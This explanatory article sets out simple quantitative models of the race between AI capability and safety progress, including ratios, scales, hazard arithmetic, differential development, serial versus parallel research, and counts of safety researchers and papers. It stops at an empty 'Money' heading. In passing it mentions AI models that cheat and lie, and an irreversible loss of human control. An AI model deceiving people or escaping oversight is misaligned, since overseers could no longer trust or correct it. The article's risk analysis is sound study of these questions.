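# Simple quantitative models of the race between AI capability and safety progress

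## What the comparison between capability and safety means

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often describe its development as a race between capability and safety progress. Capability is how well AI systems perform tasks at a given date. Safety progress is growth in the knowledge and methods that make systems of a given capability less likely to cause a catastrophe. The two may move at different speeds, and a small group of quantitative models is used to work out what follows if they do. Some consist of a single ratio, like the one behind OpenAI's 2023 statement that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress. Others compare two finishing dates, solve a growth equation, or track a risk that falls as safety knowledge grows. Several 2026 proposals for pacing AI development, which means deliberately controlling when systems above a given capability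 appear, rely on such models.

The usual conclusion is that safety is losing. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported for NPR that researchers see the leading companies racing towards more capable and autonomous systems while safety falls behind. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say that capability will probably grow much faster within a year or two, and that developers cannot yet rely on any of the available fixes for models that cheat and lie. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes the concern that researchers could have less time to put safeguards in place if AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors.

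These are different complaints. "Falling behind" might refer to the speed of progress or the level reached. Christiano's version combines the speed of capability progress with the level of safety, and the worry about time concerns neither speed nor level.

### Level, growth, effort and finish

"Capability is outpacing safety" can mean that safety is at a lower level than capability, that it grows more slowly, that it gets less effort, or that it will arrive too late. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

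A level is the value of a quantity on a given date. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare levels by subtraction. Their "capability-control gap" is the consequential capability of AI systems minus the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither term has an agreed scale, so the gap is only shorthand until there is one. A toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use in *Against racing to AGI*, avoids this problem by expressing both sides in units of capability. The "safety range" is the highest capability that a developer can handle safely, and the "capability frontier" is the highest capability it has reached. Development is safe exactly when the safety range lies above the frontier. The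 sign of the difference is therefore meaningful, although somebody still has to find out where the safety range ends.

"Growing faster" can mean having a larger increment, which is the change in level between two dates, or a higher growth rate, which is that change in proportion to the level, per unit of time. A quantity with a constant growth rate g has a constant doubling time, equal to ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by g. Suppose, for illustration, that capability and safety shared a scale, capability started at 100 and doubled every two years, and safety started at 10 and doubled every year.

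| Year | Capability | Safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 4 | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| 6 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 2,560 | −960 |

Safety's growth rate is twice capability's throughout, yet between years 2 and 4 capability gains 200 points and safety only 120, and the gap keeps widening for more than four and a half years. A reader who looks at the gap in year 4 can correctly report that capability is pulling away, while one who looks at doubling times can correctly report that safety is catching up. Sienicki and Sienicki write that the gap widens whenever capability rises faster than control. Here "faster" means a larger increase per unit of time, so a higher percentage growth rate for safety would not refute their claim. A widening gap would not prove danger either. They point out that existing safeguards may still have margin to spare,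 and that a constant gap may have been unsafe all along.

The comparison also depends on the choice of scale. Multiplying every safety score in the table by 20 would put safety ahead from the start without changing its growth rate. Growth rates can therefore be useful when capability and safety have no common unit, but only if each scale has a true zero. Adding 100 points to every safety score would turn the first year's doubling, from 10 to 20, into a rise of 9 percent, from 110 to 120.

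Effort is the people, money and computing power that go into research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a developer at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute, the computing power used to train, study and run models, into capability research and 5 percent into safety research. The rest serves customers. These shares are assumptions, and a ten-to-one ratio in effort does not imply a ten-to-one ratio in progress. In the closely related *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the pace of capability research at a given capability level is proportional to the square root of the compute behind it, so four times the compute yields only twice the pace. Research capacity in that model doubles every year, while the compute that feeds it doubles every six months. It is an open question whether safety research obeys the same square-root rule. If it does, a tenfold advantage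 in compute would give capability research roughly a threefold advantage in pace.

The last comparison is which side finishes first. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on how to track AI systems that do AI research, asks whether offensive capabilities will arrive before the defences and safeguards needed to counter them. Automation could speed up both, but the paper suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Any claim about which side finishes first depends on how much safety is required, which is often left unstated. Suppose that a system at capability 400 in the table is acceptable only once safety reaches 200. Capability reaches 400 in year 4 and safety reaches 200 nearly four months later, so safety is too late despite its higher growth rate. If a safety level of 100 is enough, safety gets there eight months before capability reaches 400,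 with both growth rates unchanged.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to count safety progress per capability level rather than per year. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with systems at each capability level before stronger ones replace them. They then get less safety work done before each new level, even if their yearly output stays the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that fierce competition also pulls human and AI labour away from safety. They report that many commentators see safety progress as substantially slower than capability progress, but do not measure the difference themselves.

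### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

A gap, a growth rate or a late finish is not enough to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates it by treating an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a hazard, an approach similar to the one used in models of environmental catastrophe. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. If the rate is constant, H is h multiplied by the length of the period.

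H is not itself a probability, but one short step leads from it to one. Let S be the probability that no catastrophe has happened so far. During a brief interval dt, the catastrophe strikes in a fraction h·dt of the cases that have survived, so S shrinks at the rate dS/dt = −hS. Starting from S = 1, the solution is S = exp(−H). The probability of catastrophe by the end of the period is therefore

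P = 1 − exp(−H).

If the hazard rate is 0.01 a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Adding up twelve monthly risks of 1 percent would give 12 percent, which is slightly too high because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it didn't happen in an earlier one. The difference is small over one year, but over ten years H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent, while addition would give an impossible 120 percent.

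In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) illustrates the same arithmetic with a patient who has advanced heart disease. The patient's chance of dying on any given day is small, but the risk "relentlessly accumulates" for as long as they put off surgery. The example also shows that both acting and waiting can be dangerous, since people die of disease and old age while they wait for safer AI.

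The formula also gives the hazard H for a given probability of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the probability at 75 percent over a full-speed takeoff. That period runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.39. If safety research halves the hazard, H drops to 0.69 and the probability to 50 percent, so the probability falls by only a third. When the hazard is small, halving it nearly halves the probability. For example, halving an H of 0.12 lowers the probability from 11 percent to just under 6. So when someone claims that a safety method halves the risk, it matters whether they mean the hazard or the probability, especially for people who think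 the danger is large.

How speed affects H depends on which kinds of hazard it includes. State hazard builds up over the time people spend operating a system of a given capability. Step hazard comes from each advance to a more capable system, however fast or slow the advance is. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which by itself increases state hazard and doesn't change step hazard. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how people use the extra months, chiefly for safety research, because what they learn early also makes later, stronger models safer.

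The main unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, which the paper notes no one has yet quantified. The paper cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, for the view that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. That may well be true, but a hazard model needs the size of the effect, and this view gives only its direction.

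### The order in which technologies arrive

The idea underneath these models predates the current AI industry. In *Existential Risks*, published in 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of the ban could be fatal. What people can influence is how fast different technologies develop and, to some extent, in what sequence. He proposed "differential technological development": slow down the dangerous technologies and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of the others. (The term was new; Nielsen (2024) notes that the concept was not.)

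Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology. He argued that defences should be in place before many independent powers acquire offensive capabilities, because a technology is extremely hard to contain once many people have it. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to be developed before new warfare agents. He considered a development that helps offence and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless it comes from a country one trusts.

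Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* restated the principle, and *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) reproduces it in an outline of the book's argument. By then Bostrom had a sharper reply to the objection that feasible technologies will be developed anyway. He argued that even if they will, a technology's effects still depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what context, so policy should attend to the "relative speed" of different technologies (quoted in the explainer *Differential technological development*). A later working paper, *Differential technology development*, uses the term "relative timing" and gives the example of climate policy, where governments have favoured low-emission technologies without stopping energy use.

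According to the reference entry *Differential progress*, the proposal began as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. The hazard arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Suppose all the danger in the table's race falls between capability reaching 400 and safety reaching 200, an interval of nearly four months. With a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, the probability of catastrophe is about 4 percent. Halving the speed of both sides doubles the interval and raises the probability to a little over 7 percent. Bringing safety forward by four months instead eliminates the interval at any speed. If the danger came from the step to 400 itself, halving both speeds would change nothing, because safety would still be at 160 when capability reached 400.

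This result assumes that people can change the pace of either capability or safety progress without affecting the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they present the contrary argument that slowing capability may also slow safety, because safety researchers need capable systems to study and those systems may do some of the research themselves. Bostrom's 2002 discussion of differential technological development shows that the choice of which technology to speed up can depend on such links. He counted superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies worth having early despite its dangers, because it would shorten the period in which dangerous nanotechnology existed without adequate defences, whereas early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. People who now cite the same principle as a reason to slow AI down are making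 a different assumption about which technology protects against which.

### What a simple model is for

A model with two curves and a hazard rate is useful for making assumptions explicit and finding which of them change the answer. It should not be expected to predict the date or probability of a catastrophe. Bostrom describes his 2026 models as lenses that each show some of the considerations, and he regards a full evaluation as out of reach. The simplest of them is a good example of this kind of model.

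Suppose that people alive today have on average 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by holding death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. Suppose also that launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any x below about 97 percent. This figure is the break-even risk given the two life expectancies, not an estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is.

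The result depends mainly on whether medicine could defeat ageing at all, and very little on whether that would add one millennium or ten. If superintelligence added only 20 years, leaving people 60 years to live instead of 1,400, the acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent. Raising the 1,400 to 14,000 would only increase the acceptable risk to more than 99 percent. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, and leaves out the option of waiting for safer systems. It also counts only people who are already alive. Someone who gives weight to future generations as well has far more to lose from extinction and needs a different calculation, which Bostrom leaves for later work.

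## The ratio of safety progress to capability progress

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capability separately, because the two are correlated and its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It then qualified this by adding that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases." OpenAI did not define either quantity or say how high the ratio should be.

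Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added the sentence calling for this ratio to rise after sending a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* reproduces Soares's reply to that passage of the draft. He wrote that capability had traditionally run far ahead of alignment, and that if capability progress stopped that day, alignment would still need many years to catch up. If developers kept to the current ratio, "or even a slightly better one", he wrote, everyone would die. Soares does not claim that his comment led to the new sentence, which does not address his concern that the ratio could rise and still be fatally low.

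The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, replied to the plan without discussing the ratio at all. He counted in years. Advances in capability "burn timeline", he argued, even when the systems themselves are harmless, because they bring the dangerous ones closer. The forecasting site Metaculus had put superintelligence at around 2043 and had since moved it to 2031, so alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. (He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.)

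Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same complaint about racing, which can be quantified with Alexander's dates. If safety research yields the same amount every year, researchers would have to work 2.5 times as fast to do twenty years' work in eight and keep the ratio of safety progress to capability progress unchanged. OpenAI holds that better models do make them faster. On these numbers, the disagreement is about whether the speed-up is larger or smaller than a factor of 2.5, and neither side gave an estimate.

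### Three ratios with the same name

Let S be the level of safety and C the level of capability, and write ΔS and ΔC for what each gains over some period. "The ratio of safety to capability" can then mean at least three things:

- the level ratio, S/C;
- the increment ratio, ΔS/ΔC, which is the safety gained per unit of capability gained;
- the growth-rate ratio, (ΔS/S)/(ΔC/C), which is the percentage growth of safety divided by that of capability.

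Suppose C starts at 100 and doubles every year, while S starts at 10 and multiplies by 2.5 every year.

| Year | C | S | Gap (C − S) | Level ratio | Increment ratio, past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0.10 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 25 | 175 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 400 | 62.5 | 337.5 | 0.156 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 391 | 1,209 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 15,259 | 10,341 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
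| 10 | 102,400 | 95,367 | 7,033 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 11 | 204,800 | 238,419 | −33,619 | 1.16 | 1.40 |

The level ratio rises from the start, but the gap nearly quadruples in two years and keeps widening until year nine. The gap closes after about ten years and four months, when the level ratio, growing by a factor of 1.25 each year, has made up the initial factor of ten. The increment ratio explains both the rising level ratio and the widening gap. The level ratio rises whenever the increment ratio is above it, just as a student's average rises with any mark above the average. The gap narrows only once the increment ratio passes 1, which happens in the tenth year.

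The growth-rate ratio stays at 150/100, or 1.5, every year. Someone who interpreted OpenAI's ratio as one of growth rates would therefore report no increase, even though safety goes from a tenth of capability to overtaking it. The growth-rate ratio also depends on the length of the period. Over two years, S grows by 525 percent and C by 300 percent, which makes the ratio 1.75. Continuous growth rates avoid this problem because their ratio is ln 2.5 divided by ln 2, or 1.32, for any period, but people who quote percentages rarely use them.

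The opposite case is more worrying: a ratio of progress can improve for some time from a bad starting point while safety falls further behind. OpenAI wrote of a ratio of *progress*, which fits the increment ratio or the growth-rate ratio better than the level ratio. Let C go from 100 to 200 to 400 again, and let S go from 50 to 60 to 100. The increment ratio doubles, from 0.1 in the first year to 0.2 in the second, and the growth-rate ratio more than triples, from 0.2 to 0.67. Either increase is what OpenAI asked for, yet over the two years the level ratio has halved, from 0.50 to 0.25, and the gap has grown from 50 to 300.

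A developer can also raise the increment ratio by slowing capability progress, without doing more safety research. If safety still gains 15 points a year, cutting the yearly capability gain from 100 points to 50 doubles the ratio. OpenAI's sentence doesn't specify whether safety progress should speed up or capability progress should slow down, but OpenAI says in the same post that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe and that developers may need to coordinate on slowing down.

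A rising ratio also doesn't show that there is enough safety. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post, uses invented graphs to illustrate its author's intuitions that capabilities are improving exponentially and that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that alignment is not improving enough to match the higher stakes. Neither S nor C measures those stakes. If they rise steeply with capability, the ratio that developers need rises too, and the actual ratio may be rising too slowly to match it.

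### The choice of scale

The calculations above assumed that S and C were given. In practice, someone has to choose their units, and that choice can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose that safety (S) gains 10 points a year while capability (C) doubles every year, which is how many people picture the race. After four years, S has gone from 10 to 50 and C from 100 to 1,600, so the level ratio has fallen from 0.10 to 0.03. If we replace C with its base-2 logarithm, which rises by one point with each doubling, capability goes from 6.6 to 10.6 and the level ratio rises from 1.5 to 4.7. Changing the scale reverses the trend even though the AI systems are the same. Both scales are defensible. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles, as do the revenues of the companies that sell these systems, but someone who thinks each doubling is an equal step forward will prefer the logarithm.

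The trick can also make the picture look worse. In the earlier table, the level ratio rose from 0.10 to 0.156 in two years. If the damage a system can do grows with the square of its score, one might reasonably square C, and the ratio then falls from 0.001 to 0.0004.

Applying the same transformation to both quantities is safer because it preserves the date when safety overtakes capability, but it can still reverse the trend in the gap. In the table, the original gap grows from 90 to 337.5 in the first two years, while the gap between the base-10 logarithms shrinks from 1.0 to 0.81. The overtaking date stays at ten years and four months because equal quantities have equal logarithms. However, that date is meaningful only if one point of safety and one point of capability were comparable to begin with.

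Risk is the most natural source of comparable units. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by exp(−1.03), or about 0.36. One could define a unit of safety as the amount of research that divides the hazard by e (about 2.7). A year of research is then 1.03 units, and two years at the same rate would cut the hazard to about 13 percent of its original level.

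In the model, three quarters of the hazard of a full-speed takeoff comes from the upper half of the capability index, so a point in the upper half is on average three times as dangerous as a point in the lower half. If developers kept S/C constant on that index, the danger would grow. To make the upper half no more hazardous than the lower, they would need an extra ln 3, or 1.10, units of safety. That would take about 13 months of research at the example's rate, but at full speed capability passes through the upper half in three months.

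A justified scale would look like this, but the numbers here are assumptions. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges, nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. Until someone does, "the ratio is 0.1" tells us only what the chosen scoring rules produce, and to claim that "the ratio is rising" we need at least a reason to use those scores rather than their logarithms or squares.

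### Ratios for single projects

OpenAI's sentence is about a whole company or field. Researchers more often use a ratio to decide whether a particular project is worth doing, because a lot of safety research also makes AI systems more capable.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, work this out in the most detail. They call a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety work a "capabilities externality". Making a model more truthful, for instance, can mean making it more accurate, which is a capability. They therefore advise researchers to work on the other parts of truthfulness, which are honesty and calibration (having the right degree of confidence). Training a model on what users prefer has a similar side effect, because users prefer smarter models. Capability work can also improve safety. Pretraining, the general training a model gets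 before any specialised task, makes it more robust as well as more accurate.

In Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, researchers measure their method's effect on a safety metric and then its effect on a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures to classify. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the test with anomaly detection, a model's ability to notice inputs unlike those it has learned from. Among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better. A method that only moves a model along this trend has made it no safer than it would have been by default. If ordinary models gained half a point of detection for every point of accuracy, for example, a method that raised accuracy by one point and detection by half a point would only be following the trend.

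| Method | Accuracy gain | Detection gain | Detection gain expected by default | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better general training | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mixed method | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection-only method | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Better general training has a larger effect on the safety metric than the detection-only method, but it fails the test. The mixed method passes, though it would fail the stricter version that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend to cautious researchers, which is to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. They use the term "safety-capabilities ratio", but a literal ratio would be a poor measure here because the detection-only method adds no capability, so its ratio would be infinite even if it improved safety by only a hundredth of a point. Their comparison instead measures the safety gain beyond the default trend. This has the considerable advantage of requiring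 no common unit for safety and capability, only a slope that researchers can estimate from existing models.

It still has limits. A researcher who picks an insensitive measure of capability will find no externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to show that total risk is lower, and a surplus on the safety metric does not establish that. The mixed method also adds eight points of accuracy, and they argue that raw intelligence can help or harm safety.

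A much more lenient test, which has circulated on forums where alignment researchers discuss their work, counts "paths". A finding opens a path if it is substantial enough to get a name and later researchers build on it or use it in a real system. Suppose that interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, discover a new behaviour. If one later paper extends the discovery and another uses it to predict what a model will do, that makes two alignment paths. If two more papers use it to train models faster, that makes two capability paths, and the path ratio is 2:2. A project passes the test if it improves the ratio for the whole field, which the test's proposer guesses is between 1:10 and 1:1,000.

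On the most optimistic of those guesses, a project that opens nine capability paths for every alignment path should go ahead. If the field has 10 alignment paths and 100 capability paths, the project brings it to 11 and 109. The ratio rises from 0.100 to 0.101, but the difference also grows, from 90 to 98. The two measures diverge in the same way in the table of levels, but here the divergence affects which projects to work on. Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter standard would reject the project. The two tests differ so much because one compares the project with the field's poor average and the other compares it with a baseline of zero side effects.

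A small model, also from the forums, shows when the average is the right baseline. Suppose that the world builds AGI once research has accumulated K units of capability, and that the AGI is aligned if research has by then accumulated A units of alignment. Everyone else produces alignment and capability in the ratio R. A new paper adds a units of alignment and k units of capability. Without the paper, the world reaches K with RK units of alignment. With it, others need to produce only K − k units of capability, so the total is R(K − k) + a. The paper has changed the amount of alignment at the deadline by

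a − Rk.

The paper therefore helps if a/k is greater than R, which is the path test's rule. Its k units of capability displace ordinary research that would have produced Rk units of alignment, so the paper has to produce more than that. If R is 0.1, a paper with one unit of alignment and nine of capability displaces 0.9 units of alignment, for a net gain of 0.1. This gain affects the outcome only if RK was already very close to A.

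That last condition changes the rule when R is uncertain. Suppose AGI takes 1,000 units of capability and needs 300 of alignment. The paper can affect the outcome only if the field's future ratio turns out to be close to 0.3. At that ratio, its nine units of capability displace 2.7 units of alignment and it contributes only one, so it does harm. A project should therefore be judged against the ratio the field needs, even if the field's current average is much lower. Someone who believes, as Soares does, that the current ratio is far too low should not consider a project good just because it beats that ratio.

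The model also assumes that units of alignment progress can be added together and substituted for one another, whichever paper they come from. That assumption fails if an aligned AGI needs solutions to five separate problems, because no amount of progress on four of them makes up for the missing fifth. A partial solution could even have negative value if developers mistake it for a complete one and go ahead.

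People also have to estimate these ratios for their own projects, and the record is discouraging. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that asking whether work "differentially" advances alignment invited rationalisation, because a researcher can always imagine some future in which a favourite project helps. He recalls a colleague at OpenAI presenting WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. He understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Alignment researchers also developed the method of training language models on human ratings of their answers. OpenAI's raters later preferred a model trained this way to one over a hundred times larger trained without the ratings.

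Ngo relies partly on memory, and he does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad overall. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method, disputes that it mattered much to ChatGPT's success. The cases show large side effects on capability but not how much alignment progress came with them, so the true ratio might still have been favorable, though no one could calculate it. Elsewhere Ngo asks whether anybody can draw a clear line between alignment research and capabilities research. Without one, we can't tell which side of the ratio a result should count toward.

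*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey in which about 70 percent of alignment researchers disagreed that alignment research should be off limits if it might also advance capabilities. Respondents also overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work.

### Two units of alignment for one of capability

The additive model supports the common argument that mixed research is good on balance if it produces two units of alignment for every unit of capability. With R at 0.1, such a project supplies two units of alignment and displaces 0.1. It would still be good on balance if the field needed a ratio of 1.9.

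Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, rejects this defence because it treats all alignment research as interchangeable. Some research is parallel, meaning that more people can get it done sooner. Other research is serial, meaning that its steps must happen in order, so adding people doesn't reduce the number of years it takes. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that can be worked on in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A trade that completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer would deliver nine tenths of the required research, yet make success impossible because only 24 years would remain for the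 25-year pieces.

Soares's example is a decisive counterexample to the two-for-one argument, because it shows that a very good ratio is compatible with disaster. It is less clear that the example describes many real decisions, since it puts AGI 26 years away, only one year more than the serial work needs. If AGI were 40 years away, the serial work could still finish after losing two years, and the trade would be excellent. If AGI were 15 years away, the serial work would fail with or without the trade.

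Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, a range of dates is more informative than a single one. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 15 and 45 years from now. The chance of having the 25 years needed is 20 in 30, or 67 percent, and the trade lowers it to 18 in 30, or 60 percent. Let q be the chance that the parallel work gets done in time without the trade, and assume that q does not depend on when AGI arrives. Success requires both kinds of work, so its probability is 0.67q without the trade and 0.60 with it. The trade is worthwhile if q is below 0.9.

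Soares in effect believes that q is close to 1. He says that parallel labour is not the bottleneck, and that people who make the two-for-one argument are using up serial time to get slightly more parallel work done. In an imagined dialogue, an opponent predicts that talent and money will pour into alignment once AGI is visibly close. Soares doubts this, and says that even such a rush would fail if much of the work is serial, because he expects at most a handful of years between the first rudimentary AGI and the end of the time available. His model therefore replaces the ratio with two empirical questions: how much of the remaining work is serial, and how likely the parallel part is to get done anyway.

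Soares's evidence on the serial part is historical. General relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each took someone years of rethinking basic concepts, and he doubts that a crowd could have done it faster. Fields often build on subtly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas, finds better ones. He places theoretical work on the nature of minds and optimisation at the serial end, and experiments on the behaviour of current models at the parallel end. He is therefore less worried about capability side effects from theory, provided researchers don't publish the dangerous parts. He still weighs serial progress against the calendar time it uses up.

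One commenter on Soares's LessWrong note asks whether building AGI also has a serial part. If it does, and that part determines when AGI arrives, then alignment researchers who contribute to parallel capability work do not bring AGI closer. Soares's objection would then not apply to many projects that mix alignment and capability work, unless the remaining path to AGI is mostly scaling up known methods, which the commenter suspects is Soares's view. Another commenter asks how large the effect on timing is, since most actions have some influence on when AGI arrives and other consequences may matter more.

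The most important disagreement is over what kind of problem alignment is. One commenter notes that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theoretical work, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal when more people work on it, as it does in wartime. The reply in the same thread is that engineers need a well-specified problem, which alignment does not yet have. A third position is that a comprehensive theory may be unnecessary. Researchers might have methods good enough for current systems and use those systems to develop methods for the next ones, which one commenter calls "alignment escape velocity". This would break the 25-year pieces into short steps, but calendar time would still matter because each step has to finish before the next systems arrive. The commenter expects that developers would have to agree not to build systems they cannot yet align.

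Calendar years may also differ in value, which gives defenders of fast progress a reply in Soares's own terms that Alexander reconstructs in detail. Alignment researchers learn more from a strong model than from a weak one, so a year of delay just before the dangerous systems appear is worth more than a year of delay now. Rapid progress today might make that later delay possible, either by giving a careful developer enough of a lead to slow down later, or by using up the easy improvements in algorithms so that later progress has to wait while bigger computers are slowly built. In the toy model, this would mean giving up two early years to gain, say, one late year that counts for three.

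Alexander accepts the logic but doubts that the gain in safety is worth the lost time. Competitors had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so the years OpenAI used up had not given it a lasting lead. The alignment researchers he talked to in early 2023 told him that they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models.

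## Measuring effort by people, money and computing power

Effort is easier to measure than progress because researchers, dollars and computer chips have agreed units, so much of the evidence that safety is falling behind is about effort. Safety's share of effort is small in most counts, but it ranges from about 1 percent to more than 8 percent, mainly because the counts use different definitions of safety and compare it with different totals.

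### Researchers

The most detailed headcount, which circulated on forums for alignment researchers in 2025, estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one), with another 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. By these figures, the technical field doubled in three years, growing 26 percent a year. The method was to list some 70 organisations and guess from their websites, staff profiles and publications how many people work on safety.

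A curve fitted to the same data gives slower growth, 21 percent a year. One reason is that the fit uses each organisation's present size for every year it has existed. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded, which inflates the early numbers and lowers the estimated growth rate.

The total is probably too low. A researcher at one Berkeley centre counted about 18 technical staff there, while the list had 10. The list gives OpenAI 15, but Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that just one of its safety teams had about 25 members when the company disbanded it. One reader noticed that the author always revised the figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200. Some omissions are correct, though. The list has no entry for xAI, where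 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

The number may also be out of date. According to a spring 2026 review of hiring, 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to complete research fellowships in AI safety this year. Many are junior and some will leave, but if even a third of all the fellows stayed, the technical field would roughly double in a year.

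No equally careful headcount exists for capability research. OpenAI's staff grew from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, but those figures include salespeople, lawyers and safety researchers. Dividing 3,000 by 15 to get a ratio of 200 to 1 would therefore be a poor measure of relative effort.

### Papers

Analysts often use papers as a proxy for research effort because they are public, although they are an output of research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. The share about safety rose from 0.3 percent (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3 percent (999 papers) in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

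The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks the research literature, gives a much lower share. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 percent of AI research. Newer ETO data, which extend to 2024, allow a rough update. The *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. According to *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3 percent.

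ETO reports the lower share despite using the broader definition. It counts work on explaining AI decisions, on bias and on putting particular conceptions of fairness into practice, which the conference study mostly files under other headings. But ETO divides by the entire AI literature, including those 200,000 medical articles, while the conference study divides by papers at the venues where researchers present new methods. The conference figure is the better guide to what machine-learning specialists work on, but it misses the preprints, reports and blog posts where much safety work appears. The conference study found only nine papers in eight years on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

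The conference study also shows that a headcount of safety organisations can miss many of the people writing safety papers. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text in 2026, about 16 percent. Even allowing for the tenth of affiliations that the study estimates it overlooked, most of the growth has come from people outside the known organisations. It is less certain whether they work on the same problem, because the study did not score how relevant each paper was to catastrophic risk.

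Publications are a poor guide to how an individual company divides its effort between capability and safety. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to sort three developers' research output by title, and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Commenters pointed out that the count left out many safety posts that Anthropic puts on a separate site. A more basic problem is that developers publish much of their safety work but rarely publish the research that improves their best models. A company could therefore put 95 percent of its effort into capability and still publish mostly safety research.

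### Money

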